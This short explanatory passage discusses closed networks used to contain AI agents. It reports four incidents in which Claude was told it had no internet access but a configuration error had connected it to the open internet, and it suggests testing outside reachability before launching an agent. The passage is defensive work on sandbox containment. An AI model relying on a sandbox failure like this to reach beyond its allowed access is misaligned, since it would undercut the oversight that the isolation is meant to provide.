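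Closed networks are hard to maintain because each new tool needs its own settings and many jobs require the web. They can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic found four earlier incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A firm can guard against this by trying to reach an outside address from inside the network before starting the agent and after any change to the settings.
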